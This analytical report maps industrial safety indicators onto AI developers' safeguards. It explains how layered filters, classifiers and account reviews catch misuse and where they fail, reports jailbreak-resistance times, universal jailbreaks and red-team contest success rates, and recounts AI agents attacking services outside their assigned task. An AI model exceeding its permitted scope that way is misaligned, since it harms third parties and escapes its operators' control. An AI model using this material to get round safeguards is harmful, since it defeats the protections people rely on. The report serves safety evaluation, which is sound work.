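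Defining the desired outcome as use of the model only by approved people, and only for approved purposes, would fix part of this problem. The lagging indicator would then include the Mythos group. From 21 April, the leading results would have been good and the lagging result poor, which HSE takes as a sign that the control is ineffective. That diagnosis would have been correct, because vetting applicants carefully does not stop people from getting in through a contractor. The warning would have come no earlier, however, because the control failed on its first day and there was no gradual decline for a monthly reading to detect.

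This is one case, with no reported attack, and it can't show how often restricted models leak. It does show that many people may have a way in even when the list of organisations is short, because every organisation has staff and suppliers. A famous restricted model also gives outsiders a reason to look for a way in. An outsider would gain much less by posing as a welder on a chemical site, where the supervisor probably knows the crew by sight.

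A stolen or shared account raises a similar problem, because the identity check establishes who applied but does not show who is using the account six months later. OpenAI has responded with account controls, including hardware security keys for individual Daybreak users from 1 September and the approved networks for GPT-6 Cyber. These should make remote theft harder, and a developer can easily count how many accounts comply. They do less to stop an approved user from letting a colleague use the account or running a request as a favour. When OpenAI announced its tiers in February, May and August, it gave no figures for grants refused, withdrawn or found misused, so outsiders could not calculate even the literal lagging indicator.

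### Agents that leave the permitted scope

Prohibited use can occur even when a verified user has honest intentions, because the model may go beyond its assigned task. OpenAI's own AI agents broke into Hugging Face from OpenAI's test environments while pursuing an assigned task. A permit system would treat this like a fitter opening the wrong pipe. That event counts under HSE's lagging indicator whatever the fitter intended, and the AI version should work the same way. Recording such events separately from deliberate misuse would help, since better vetting of users would not prevent them.

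OpenAI has since built a test for this fault. It gives the model a hard task, leaves weakly protected services within its reach, and counts any attack on them as a violation. Riley reports that, without the safety instructions used in deployment, GPT-5.6-Cyber committed violations in 5.51% of graded runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. With the instructions, OpenAI observed no violations by GPT-6 Cyber.

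OpenAI was opening the model with the worse record to every Red customer that month, while GPT-6 Cyber went to a select few. The 5.51% is a repeatable measurement of a known weakness, like a pressure test on a hose, and it would make a better leading indicator than the number of completed forms. It is not a forecast of what customers will see, because the test is designed to tempt the model.

OpenAI advises customers to specify which systems and actions they have authorised and to enforce those limits with permission settings. These limits depend on the user describing the permitted scope honestly. If an impostor adds a company to the list of targets, an agent that keeps strictly to the list does not protect that company.

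## Usage enforcement compared with instruments and alarms

Most people who use an AI model have not been vetted, so the developer has to judge them by what they ask for, using filters, account reviews and bans. At HSE's storage site, the counterparts are the sensors that track the liquid level in the tanks and the alarms that should sound before a tank overflows.

### One request through the safeguards

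OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model in September, explains how its filters handle biology, chemistry and computer security. It gives troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus as an example of dual-use work, which has both legitimate and harmful applications. OpenAI's safeguards restrict such help for ordinary users.

The first safeguard is Astra itself, which OpenAI trained to refuse disallowed requests. OpenAI trained the filters separately so that they would be less likely to make the same mistakes as Astra. A fast classifier checks whether each conversation concerns one of the sensitive subjects. It looks only at the topic, so even a student's homework question about viruses could trigger it. Flagged conversations go to a slower model, the safety reasoner, which compares Astra's answer with a written classification of threats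 and blocks the answer if it falls into a high-risk category.

For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that monitor the numerical patterns inside Astra while it writes. If the patterns suggest that harmful text is coming, the system pauses the answer until a separate check either blocks it or lets it continue.

OpenAI may also act against the account. Accounts that cross a risk threshold can go to a deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. This review depends on a record of earlier activity, because OpenAI looks for patterns such as repeated attempts to chain exploits together. OpenAI may then monitor the account more closely, suggest that the user apply for trusted access, restrict some capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. It can also switch the account to stricter rules, under which Astra refuses most of the dual-use security requests it would normally answer.

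Reviewers cannot always tell whose behaviour they are looking at, because a company that builds Astra into its own product may serve thousands of customers through one account. OpenAI lets such companies attach an identifier to each customer's requests so that it can act against one customer without cutting off the rest, but the identifier is optional.

### The alarm pair and its literal translation

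HSE's indicators for alarms are easy to translate.

| | Instruments and alarms | Usage enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Desired safety outcome | Safety-critical instruments and alarms correctly indicate when the process exceeds safe limits | Safeguards correctly identify and stop uses that the developer's policy forbids |
| Leading indicator | Percentage of functional tests completed to schedule | Percentage of safeguard tests completed to schedule |
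| Leading indicator | Percentage of repairs to faulty instruments and alarms completed to schedule | Percentage of known safeguard weaknesses fixed to schedule |
| Lagging indicator | Number of instruments and alarms that fail to operate as designed, in use or in testing | Number of times safeguards fail to stop a forbidden use, in service or in testing |

The indicators complement each other at the storage site. Suppose each of the 160 tanks has one high-level alarm, and the crew should test them all every quarter. The crew tests 152 and finds four faults. If it had tested only 80, it would probably have found about two, and the lagging indicator would have looked better. But the first leading indicator would have dropped from 95% to 50%, so a manager would know not to trust the lower count.

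A developer would get some of the same benefit, since skipped tests and overdue fixes are useful warnings. However, unlike the site with its alarms, nobody has a complete list of the ways to misuse a model, so a developer could finish 100% of its scheduled tests and still miss kinds of misuse its staff hadn't thought of.

It is also less clear what counts as one failure in usage enforcement. HSE counts faulty devices, so a broken alarm counts once however many times the tank fills. One weak spot in a classifier could let through thousands of requests, and the developer has to decide whether to count the weak spot or the requests. Counting weak spots is more useful for planning repairs, while counting requests gives a better idea of how much harm the weak spot could have caused.

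Failures of usage enforcement in service are harder to find than failures at the storage site, where an alarm that failed to sound may be discovered when a tank overflows. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes two ways of finding violations on services covered by the Act, automatic detection and user reports. A harmful request that gets past the detectors will rarely appear in user reports, because the person who made it got what they wanted. Most entries in the lagging indicator would therefore come from testing.

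### A tank has a true level

Anyone with a dipstick can confirm that a tester has filled a tank to 95%, but before a usage filter can be tested, someone has to decide which requests it should stop.

A few kinds of forbidden content can be detected almost as directly as an instrument takes a reading. Anthropic compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known child sexual abuse images. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), matches led to 12,614 of the 15,079 reports the company sent to the US child-protection clearing house in the first half of 2026. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for abuse images missing from the fingerprint catalogue, which is closer to making a judgement.

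Biology requests depend much more on judgement. SecureBio, a nonprofit biosecurity group, gave Astra and its safeguards a set of requests that it thought they should refuse. OpenAI reports that they refused 82.9%. Some of the remaining 17.1% may be failures, but OpenAI's policy may allow others, since SecureBio wrote its own list. Defining a refusal also took judgement, because the test included "soft" refusals, where a panel of AI models decided that the reply did not substantively answer the question. A simple count would also give a vague hint and a detailed protocol equal weight, and SecureBio had warned in an earlier assessment that replies that were not refusals could vary substantively in risk.

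The correct response also depends on the account, since vetted users can get answers that ordinary users cannot, and flagged users get fewer than ordinary users do. A developer can specify the account type in each test, but after deployment it cannot identify a failure from the text alone.

OpenAI asks experts to check its test cases. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the filters on that model family caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of high-risk computer-security cases in a deliberately difficult set. At 94.8%, the filters would miss 52 cases in 1,000. If a second panel of experts disagreed with the first on 3% of those cases, it would change 30 of the expected answers. A small change in the number of misses could therefore come from a new panel rather than a change in the filters.

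### Repairs that change the alarm

Replacing a faulty level sensor normally doesn't change the set point, which is the level at which the alarm sounds. But a developer may respond to a missed request by retraining a classifier, lowering its threshold or rewriting the policy, and each of these changes which requests set off the alarm.

OpenAI says the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in that family, block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on previous models. This change would have sharply raised the number of blocked requests at launch even if nobody had changed their behaviour. OpenAI chose a more cautious setting, accepting that it would inconvenience some legitimate users. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, a news article about the launch, notes that engineers checking code for vulnerabilities or verifying chemistry results might now face refusals,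 delays and account reviews.

SecureBio's tests found a similar trade-off when comparing GPT-5.6 Sol with Astra. The share of listed requests refused rose from 66.2% for Sol to 82.9% for Astra, while the share of harmless requests allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%. In 1,000 requests of each kind, wrongly allowed requests would fall from 338 to 171 and wrongly refused requests would rise from 10 to 47. The literal lagging indicator would show only the fall in wrongly allowed requests.

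HSE's wording could include false alarms, because an alarm that sounds for no reason isn't operating as designed. But the more specific failures HSE considered all end with a tank or tanker too full, at the wrong pressure, or receiving liquid at the wrong rate. Usage enforcement needs a separate indicator for false alarms, just as access tiers need one for legitimate users who are turned away.

A developer could close a reported fault on time by rewriting the policy to allow the request. That may be the right decision, since policies sometimes forbid too much, but it improves both the repair figure and the failure count without improving the filter. The equivalent at the storage site would be to repaint the maximum-fill line higher up the tank. A developer could distinguish policy changes from filter improvements by keeping one set of test requests unchanged and scoring the results under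 both the old policy and the new one.

### Several layers, one failure

A tank alarm is a separate device that a technician can test on its own. By contrast, when a harmful answer reaches an AI user, several safeguards have failed to stop it. The model did not refuse, and either the topical classifier did not flag the conversation or the safety reasoner cleared it. An earlier account review may also have missed a pattern. As with the styrene pumped into the wrong tank, someone has to decide whether to count one failure or several, and a conversation that the classifier never sent to the reasoner should not count as a reasoner failure.

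One layer can also hide a fault in another. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an example from OpenAI's next flagship model. In a test with the biology filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests to help people evade screening. Every version with full production safeguards refused the same task. SecureBio reported the weakness to OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request.

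If OpenAI had tested only the complete system, this task would have added nothing to the lagging indicator. Provided the tests were done on schedule, the results would have counted as assurance under HSE's method, even though one barrier was almost missing for this kind of request. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, says that separate tests help locate weaknesses in particular safeguards, while combined tests show how the system will behave in realistic conditions. A report to managers should show the two sets of results side by side, because adding them together would hide the kind of fault SecureBio found.

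OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 also show that several layers may add less protection than one would expect from their separate scores. For computer security, checks on the user's prompt caught 74.9% of high-risk cases, and checks on the model's answer caught 79.8%. If the two checks missed cases independently, about 5% (25.1% × 20.2%) would get past both, and the combined detection rate would be about 95%. OpenAI measured 80.6%, barely better than checking the answers alone. Assuming the three figures refer to the same set of cases, the two checks mostly missed the same ones.

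Improving one layer can also change how many answers the next layer blocks, even if misuse stays the same. When OpenAI tested the models without their filters, GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to 94.3% of severe biology prompts and Astra to 99.8%. If those rates held for 1,000 real requests of this kind, Sol would send 57 unsafe answers to the filters and Astra would send 2. A filter that stopped 90% of them would block about 51 answers from Sol and about 2 from Astra. A manager who saw only the number of blocks might conclude that misuse had fallen sharply or that the filter had stopped working.

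### Ten million requests

Harmful requests are rare, so the number of flags is hard to interpret. Suppose a model receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. A filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 950 | 9,999 | 10,949 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 9,989,001 | 9,989,051 |
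| Total | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 10,000,000 |

Only about 9% of the flagged requests are harmful. As with the misused access grants, harmless cases far outnumber harmful ones, here by almost 10,000 to 1, so even a tiny error rate makes most flags false alarms. Statisticians call the frequency of harmful requests among all requests the *base rate*.

The base rate in this example is invented, but some real problems are about as rare. OpenAI estimated that 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would violate its harassment policy, or 860 in 10 million. That figure counts bad answers in one category, not harmful requests. To make the estimate, OpenAI replayed past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model write the last reply, and labelled the results automatically. It cautions that the labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour. If the labelling system wrongly marked 5 in every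 100,000 harmless turns as violations, more than half of the apparent violations would be mistakes.

In the example, the total number of flags is a poor indicator because it barely reflects the changes that matter most, although every developer with a filter can count flags.

| What changes | Total flags | Harmful requests missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 10,949 | 50 |
| The number of harmful requests doubles | 11,898 | 100 |
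| The filter catches 50% of harmful requests instead of 95% | 10,499 | 500 |
| The false-alarm rate rises from 0.1% to 0.2% | 20,948 | 50 |

If the filter starts missing ten times as many harmful requests, the total falls by only 4%, whereas a small increase in the false-alarm rate almost doubles the total.

A slower second check makes the remaining flags more likely to be right. Suppose it confirms 90% of the harmful requests that reach it and wrongly confirms 2% of the harmless ones. It would confirm 855 harmful requests and about 200 harmless ones, so 81% of the confirmed cases would be right. But it would also release 95 harmful requests that the first filter had caught, raising the total missed from 50 to 145. A developer should therefore be cautious about banning people based on the first flag, and should also test what the second check releases.

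Scheduled tests can measure these error rates, but measuring the false-alarm rate takes far more cases. A set of 1,000 harmful requests gives a good estimate of a 95% catch rate. On 1,000 harmless requests, a filter with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would make one mistake on average, and none about 37% of the time. The developer would need tens of thousands of harmless examples to tell reliably whether the rate had doubled. OpenAI published detection rates for its GPT-5.6 filters without matching false-alarm rates, so outsiders cannot do this calculation for those filters.

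### What a count of bans measures

Every six months, Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it has banned. *Platform Security* (2025) covers the second half of 2024, and *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) covers the first half of 2025. The January edition of *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) covers late 2025, and the July edition has the newest figures.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals |
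| --- | --- | --- |
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 |

Bans fell by 37% in early 2025 and rose nearly eightfold in early 2026. A ban is like an alarm that sounded and made someone act. HSE has no leading or lagging indicator of that kind. A high count could mean that the control is working well, that there is more misuse, or that the control is triggered too easily.

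Leaving aside mistaken bans, the number of bans is roughly the number of accounts, multiplied by the share that break the rules, multiplied by the chance that the developer catches them. Suppose a developer has 10 million accounts, 2% of them break the rules, and it catches 40% of those. It bans 80,000. A year later it has 20 million accounts, has widened its rules so that the same behaviour now puts 4% of accounts in violation, and has improved its detectors enough to catch 80% of those. It bans 640,000, eight times as many, although the average user behaves as before.

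The number of bans alone cannot separate the rate of misuse from the rate of detection. With 10 million accounts, 80,000 bans could mean that 2% break the rules and the developer catches 40% of them, or that 1% break the rules and it catches 80%. The two cases would call for very different responses.

The stated scope of Anthropic's enforcement has broadened. In the August 2025 edition, Anthropic said it might act against users who had violated its Usage Policy. By January 2026, it also listed its terms of service and its rules on supported regions. The new wording may only describe more fully what the company was already doing, but it makes comparisons with earlier figures less reliable. Anthropic's help page *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists opening an account from an unsupported location as a reason for a ban. Someone banned for that may never have asked for anything harmful, and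 Anthropic does not break down the published total by reason.

Appeals give some evidence about mistaken bans. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, equal to 10.6% of the appeals it received. In the previous half-year, it reversed 1,700, or 3.3%. The increase may mean that Anthropic made more mistakes, or that its reviewers became more willing to correct them.

There were only 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans, so appeals cannot show how many of the unappealed bans were wrong. If all of those were correct, Anthropic wrongly banned about 42,000 accounts, or 0.4% of those it banned. If they were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the number would be about 1.2 million. That is probably too high, because people with a good case have more reason to appeal, though some of them will have given up or opened another account. Anthropic could narrow the range by rechecking 1,000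 bans chosen at random. It would expect to find about 4 mistakes if the low estimate were right and about 106 if the high one were.

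## Controls under deliberate attack

A usage filter's error rates apply to a particular mix of requests. If somebody finds a weak spot and tells others, the mix changes, and the old rates no longer show how much harm gets through. HSE's method assumes that hazards do not adapt to the control. A standard reliability engineering calculation shows how much the method depends on that assumption.

### How long a hidden fault lasts

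A high-level alarm can break without anyone noticing, because it sounds only when a tank is nearly full. Engineers call this a dangerous failure, since the alarm will not work when it is needed.

Suppose dangerous failures happen at random at a rate of *r* a year, and the crew tests the alarm every *t* years. Assume that a test always finds the fault and that the crew repairs it at once. A fault that begins just after a test lasts for almost the whole interval, and one that begins just before the next test lasts hardly any time. All starting points are equally likely, so the average fault lasts *t*/2. With *r* faults a year, each lasting *t*/2 years on average, the alarm is out of action for this share of the time:

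share of time failed ≈ *r* × *t*/2 = *rt*/2

If the alarm fails once every ten years (*r* = 0.1) and the crew tests it yearly (*t* = 1), the share is about 5%. This is an approximation because it ignores the fact that a broken alarm cannot break again. The exact formula, 1 − (1 − e^(−*rt*))/(*rt*), gives 4.8%. The two results are close when *rt* is well below 1.

The number of accidents also depends on the number of demands, which are the occasions when the alarm has to work. Suppose the liquid in the tank rises too high twice a year, whether or not the alarm is working. On average, 5% of those demands will come while the alarm is broken, so the site can expect 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 harmful events a year, or one every ten years.

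### Demand that follows the weakness

People who want forbidden help from an AI model have good reason to try more often once they hear that a safeguard can be bypassed, whereas a tank does not overfill more often because its alarm has failed. The news can spread quickly. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, give the example of an incident response team dealing with a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that someone has posted on social media.

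Suppose word of the hole raises the demand rate from 2 a year to 200 a year while the hole is open. The control is still in a failed state 5% of the time, but the expected number of harmful events is now 200 × 0.05 = 10 a year.

| | Demand independent of the control | Demand follows the weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of time failed | 5% | 5% |
| Failed tests expected in ten years | 1 | 1 |
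| Rate of demand while the control works | 2 a year | 2 a year |
| Rate of demand while it is failed | 2 a year | 200 a year |
| Harmful events | 0.1 a year | 10 a year |
| Share of demands stopped | 95% | 16% |

The two controls have identical test records, although one allows a hundred times as much harm as the other. The reason is in the last row. In the right-hand column, the control faces an average of 11.9 demands a year, 1.9 while it works and 10 while it does not, so it stops only 16% of them. Yearly tests measure the share of *time* that a control works. A manager can treat this as the share of *demands* it stops only if demands arrive independently of whether the control is working.

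The harmful events also come in a burst. One hole opens in ten years and stays open for about six months, during which roughly 100 harmful events happen. The lagging indicator would show the problem if the developer noticed these events, but people who get a forbidden answer rarely report it, so the recorded count might stay at zero throughout.

Weekly testing would reduce the formula's estimate from 10 harmful events a year to about 0.2, but the formula assumes that a test always finds the fault. That is reasonable for an alarm, but a safeguard test finds a weakness only if the tester happens to try an attack that exploits it.

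If each test has a chance *q* of finding the hole, the hole stays open on average for *t*(1/*q* − 1/2). On average, the first test comes *t*/2 after the hole opens, and the developer then needs 1/*q* − 1 more tests. Monthly tests that find the hole one time in five would leave it open for 4.5 months on average and allow about 7.5 harmful events a year, which is hardly better than perfect tests once a year. A developer that repeats the same test set every month may do worse still, because a set that missed a hole in January will probably miss it in February too. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) include how often to monitor a deployed system among the open questions they collected for the US standards agency NIST in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*.

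Attackers can also raise *r*. The rate at which people discover holes in a safeguard depends on how many are looking and how hard they try, whereas the rate at which a hose wears out depends on the hose and how the crew uses it. If searching raised *r* from 0.1 to 2 a year, a control tested yearly would be in a failed state about 57% of the time, according to the exact formula. Last year's failure rate is therefore a poor guide if the model has since become more useful to criminals.

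### One hole for everyone

If each of the storage site's 160 tank alarms is out of order 5% of the time, independently of the others, about eight will be out of order on a typical day. A crew that tests 20 of them will get a rough idea of the condition of the rest, and no single fault will leave the whole site unprotected.

A developer usually runs the same safeguards for all its ordinary users. If those safeguards have one serious hole 5% of the time, the average is the same as for the alarms, but while the hole is there, nobody's requests are properly checked. IET's *HSE’s message to the cyber security community plus Q&A* (2018), the record of an HSE keynote, describes a similar danger at industrial plants. It calls cybersecurity a common cause failure because one attack can compromise all of a plant's control and safety systems at once. In HSE's accident model, disaster occurs when holes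 in several barriers happen to line up, and an attacker can line them up on purpose.

A leading indicator may also have no decline to detect, because the flaw may have been in the safeguard since release and the only change is that somebody finds it. In the terms of Assumption 1, the time between a detectable weakness and a dangerous one can shrink to hours. HSE warns that audits can be too infrequent to detect rapid change, which is one of its reasons for using indicators between them. A monthly indicator is also too infrequent for a flaw that goes from undiscovered to widely known in an afternoon.

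The developer has two advantages. One repair to a shared safeguard protects every user, whereas a crew that discovers a bad batch of alarms has to visit 160 tanks. An attacker's search for a weakness can also leave traces. OpenAI's account reviews look for repeated suspicious attempts, and a sudden rise in blocked requests from a few accounts could warn the developer before an attack succeeds. A patient attacker will try to hide the scale of the search, so this warning is most useful against careless attackers.

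### How long safeguards hold

The most regular public measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. Its red team, which is authorised to attack safeguards so that developers can fix them, often looks for a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that works across many forbidden requests. Xander Davies, who leads the team, told researchers in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that every system it had tested up to late 2025 was vulnerable. However, the time some models lasted under attack had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months.

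AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published the same month, contains a similar finding. Computer Weekly reports that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours across generations of models. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) puts the increase at roughly 40-fold, which fits Davies's figures of 10 minutes and 7 hours, a 42-fold increase.

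These averages hide large differences within individual models. On one model that Davies described, it took about 5 hours to get help with a narrow category of biological misuse, but only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. The stronger biology result reflects where the developer had put its effort. Davies found little connection between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack, and attributed the gains to investment in safeguards such as separate classifiers. A developer that reported only the biology figure would leave out the model's weaker protection against other harms.

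In February 2026 AISI announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that Davies's team had got past the safeguards on the newest version of ChatGPT in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. That is close to the previous year's 7 hours, but the models and subjects differed, so the similarity doesn't show that progress had stopped.

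The best results for defenders came in July, when the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions. It estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro broke, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either of the stronger two below an estimated $14,000, and the costs for the four models differed by more than a hundredfold. This is a real improvement, since Davies had said seven months earlier that every system fell. But FAR.AI can vouch for the safeguards only up to $14,000, and some criminals and most governments could spend more.

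These figures all measure hours of expert work, so they can't go straight into the *rt*/2 formula, which needs a failure rate. Converting them would require knowing how much effort attackers are making. If a safeguard lasts 7 hours against AISI's specialists and amateurs are 100 times slower, 700 members of an online forum could put in the necessary 700 hours in one evening by spending an hour each. Human hours are a poor unit when software does the searching, as in AISI's February result.

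### What a prize contest adds

The Frontier Model Forum lists bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to find and report weaknesses, among its methods for testing AI safeguards. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, the security company Gray Swan and AISI ran a contest that was then the largest public exercise of this kind. Participants tried to get AI agents (models that can take actions as well as write text) to do any of 44 specified harmful things. Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. Prizes totalled $171,800.

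About 3.4% of attempts succeeded, but participants could try again. If each attempt had an independent 3.4% chance, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts and about an 82% chance in 50. Real attempts are not independent, since people learn from refusals and copy what worked, so a persistent attacker's chances are probably higher. A leading indicator that reported the share of single attempts stopped, here 96.6%, would make the safeguards look much stronger than they are against someone who keeps trying.

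Many participants may have exploited the same weakness, so the 62,000 successes are also not a count of separate weaknesses. The contest rewarded participants for finding ways past the controls, not for behaving like typical users. Prize money came to $2.77 per success, which is very cheap for test data.

### The case for learning from attacks

A developer may be better placed than a chemical site, mainly because it has so much more data. If an alarm fails at a rate of 0.1 a year, the site's crew would find it broken once in ten yearly tests, which is far too few failures to show whether the alarm is getting worse. Gray Swan's participants produced tens of thousands of failures in a month. A developer that draws its tests from recent attacks does not have to guess what people will try, and it can measure a change in the success rate within days.

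A developer can also make repairs faster. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers can continuously patch new vulnerabilities. AISI's testers pass their findings to the companies, which try to fix the problems and report back. AISI says its biosecurity work with OpenAI and Anthropic uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities. The rise from minutes to hours is some evidence that such work makes systems harder to attack overall, rather than just moving attackers to other vulnerabilities.

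In the example with 200 demands a year, closing the hole after one week instead of six months would cut the number of harmful events from about 100 to about 4. But the developer can't start the repair until it knows about the hole.

How soon a developer finds out about a jailbreak depends on who else knows. If someone posts one on social media, harmful requests may jump, but the developer can read the same post. If the jailbreak attracts 1,000 harmful requests a day and the developer fixes it in two days, the total is 2,000. A careful attacker who tells nobody might make one request a day for six months, or about 180. The public jailbreak produces more requests, but the private one may be more dangerous because the person using it has a plan and six months to pursue it. The outsiders who gained access to Mythos Preview also kept their method private, though only for two weeks.

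The example of 200 demands a year is therefore pessimistic in one respect, because it requires many attackers to know about a vulnerability for months without the developer finding out. That could happen in a closed criminal forum, but the vulnerability becomes harder to keep secret as more people learn of it.

Attack data have a similar bias. Contest participants report their successful attacks because they want the prize, and AISI's staff report theirs because it is their job. In ordinary use, the developer mostly sees the attempts it blocked, which show what the filter can recognise but little about the requests it missed.

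Quick patches also require the developer to control the copy of the model that people use. Davies's team found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. A developer can improve the next version of an open-weight model but cannot make users replace the old one.

The reply is convincing for hosted models and for weaknesses that become public. In those cases, a developer that tests continuously with fresh attacks can know more about its control than the operators of HSE's site know about their alarms. The reply is much less convincing for weaknesses that an attacker keeps secret. The schedule-based indicators in HSE's pair also would not distinguish a developer that uses fresh attacks from one that reruns last year's attacks.

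### Choosing a target from published figures

FAR.AI ranks the models on its leaderboard from least to most secure. The ranking can help attackers find an easy target as well as customers choose a safe supplier.

Suppose 1,000 people each make one harmful request, spread evenly over four models. Two of the models stop 99% of such requests and the other two stop 50%, so the stronger pair lets through 5 and the weaker pair 250, for a total of 255. If everyone then reads a ranking and moves to the weaker pair, 500 get through, although no safeguard has changed. The lagging indicators of the stronger pair's developers fall to zero, and their managers may mistake this for an improvement in their safeguards when the attackers have only gone elsewhere.

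Publication can still be worthwhile. An embarrassing rank gives weaker developers a reason to improve, and if they raised their safeguards from 50% to 75%, the total would drop back to 250. Attackers may not need the ranking when they can discover a weak safeguard in ten minutes of trying. How much a published figure helps them depends mainly on how precise it is. OpenAI's published detection rates show that its GPT-5.6 filters caught a smaller share of test cases in computer security than in biology, which is of limited use to an attacker. A monthly chart of detection rates by language and subject, or a list of overdue repairs, would help attackers much more.

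HSE's method does not require companies to publish their indicators, since these are for their own directors and senior managers. Gray Swan kept its 22 models anonymous during the contest. HSE became more guarded when it began inspecting sites for cyber risks. It sent the inspection reports through a secure email service, and it did not analyse differences between industries in detail, partly because doing so would have revealed who had taken part.

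### HSE's guidance on cyber attacks

Those inspections tested OG86, a separate piece of guidance that HSE published for its inspectors in March 2017. OG86 deals with the computers that run and protect industrial plants. HSE's web page *Cyber security* includes both accidents and deliberate attacks among the threats, so OG86 covers deliberate attacks, which the 2006 indicator guide leaves out.

Performance indicators have a small place in it. HSE's *Cyber Security Trial Inspections Summary Report* reproduces the agenda that inspectors used at volunteer sites between November 2017 and May 2018. The agenda lists "Performance indicators" under security monitoring, alongside reviewing security logs, keeping up with new threats and checking equipment for signs of tampering. But none of the objectives that HSE scored concerns indicators, so a site without any would apparently not have lost marks.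 The closest objective is that managers should oversee the cyber countermeasures. Neither document describes a linked pair of leading and lagging indicators.

The law is similarly lenient about safety performance indicators. Under *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015*, an operator's monitoring procedures must cover near misses, particularly those in which protective measures failed. The procedures "could also include" safety performance indicators, but don't have to.

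OG86 adds activities that are needed only if someone may be trying to break in. Sites should screen and monitor staff and contractors, remove access rights people no longer need, and follow intelligence about new threats. Where the risk justifies it, they should look for intruders through penetration testing, in which authorised testers try to break in. They should also rehearse their response to an attack and review their defences after each incident or exercise. A developer could turn several of these activities into indicators. For example, the share of access grants removed on time would cover grants that outlast a project, which HSE's permit indicators miss.

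The trial sites were weakest at the activities most relevant to a hidden intruder. No operator met every objective, and the operators had made less progress on detecting attacks and limiting the damage than on prevention. Most lacked an adequate process for withdrawing old access rights, and most had not planned any exercises. HSE expected these sites, which had volunteered, to be better prepared than the rest of the industry.

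HSE has since raised its expectations. *Moving from OG86 to ISA/IEC 62443* (Evans and Buttrick, 2025) presented the international standard as the new regulatory benchmark, and Capula's *Transitioning from OG86 to ISA/IEC 62443* (2026) dates the switch to 1 April 2026 for top-tier sites that need enhanced protection.

A developer would have to depart from OG86 on when to run attack tests. HSE told sites to establish basic monitoring before they tried penetration testing, and accepted that many sites might never find such testing reasonably practicable. That order suits a plant whose control system is hard to reach from outside. Anyone with an account can start probing a public AI model within minutes of its release, so the developer needs to start its own attack tests before then.

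## Model updates compared with plant change

Each time a developer attacks its own safeguards, the result applies only to the version of the service it tested, and the service may be different a month later. Chemical sites have a control for the same problem, which HSE calls plant change. It covers alterations to equipment, including temporary ones. Grangemouth shows why sites need it, since later modifications had left the cracker's pipework without enough support.

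### The plant-change pair and its literal translation

| | Plant change | Model update management |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Desired safety outcome | Hoses, pumps, pipes and tanks continue to work at their best after a change of specification | The service continues to meet the developer's standards after an update |
| Leading indicator | Percentage of changes with an adequate risk assessment beforehand | Percentage of updates with an adequate risk assessment before release |
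| Leading indicator | Percentage of changes authorised before staff make them | Percentage of updates authorised before release |
| Lagging indicator | Number of times equipment is below the desired standard because of deficiencies in plant change | Number of times the service is below standard because of an update |

HSE chose the authorisation figure because it can reveal danger from rushed changes. The lagging indicator would include a badly fitted valve even if nothing had leaked.

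The guide gives two versions of the first leading indicator. The version in the table comes from the guide's final list and measures whether the team looked properly for problems. The worked example uses the percentage of actions completed from a hazard and operability study, a structured review of how a process could depart from its design. This version measures whether the site dealt with the problems it found.

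HSE considered three more leading indicators. It called documentation and post-change checks important and fairly easy to measure, but dropped both to keep the list short. The third was whether the site had properly defined what counts as a plant change. HSE left this out of the final selection too, without stating a reason.

### What can change in an AI service

A developer has to settle that definition first, because it can change how an AI service behaves without touching the model itself.

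| Part of the service | Example of a change |
| --- | --- |
| Weights, the numbers a model learns in training | OpenAI retrained GPT-4o in April 2025 |
| System prompt, the standing instructions that accompany a user's request | Anthropic told its coding assistant to write less in April 2026 |
| Filters | OpenAI made its cyber safeguards stricter for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Tools and the software around the model | Anthropic changed how much earlier reasoning its coding assistant keeps, in March 2026 |
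| Serving software, which sends requests to computers and produces the text | Anthropic changed how it spread requests across servers in August 2025 |

If a developer counts only new weights as updates, the percentages leave out the other four kinds of change. Three incidents from 2025 show how much the definition matters and which problems it leaves unsolved. None of the three companies published HSE-style indicators, so this report reconstructs the readings below from the companies' accounts.

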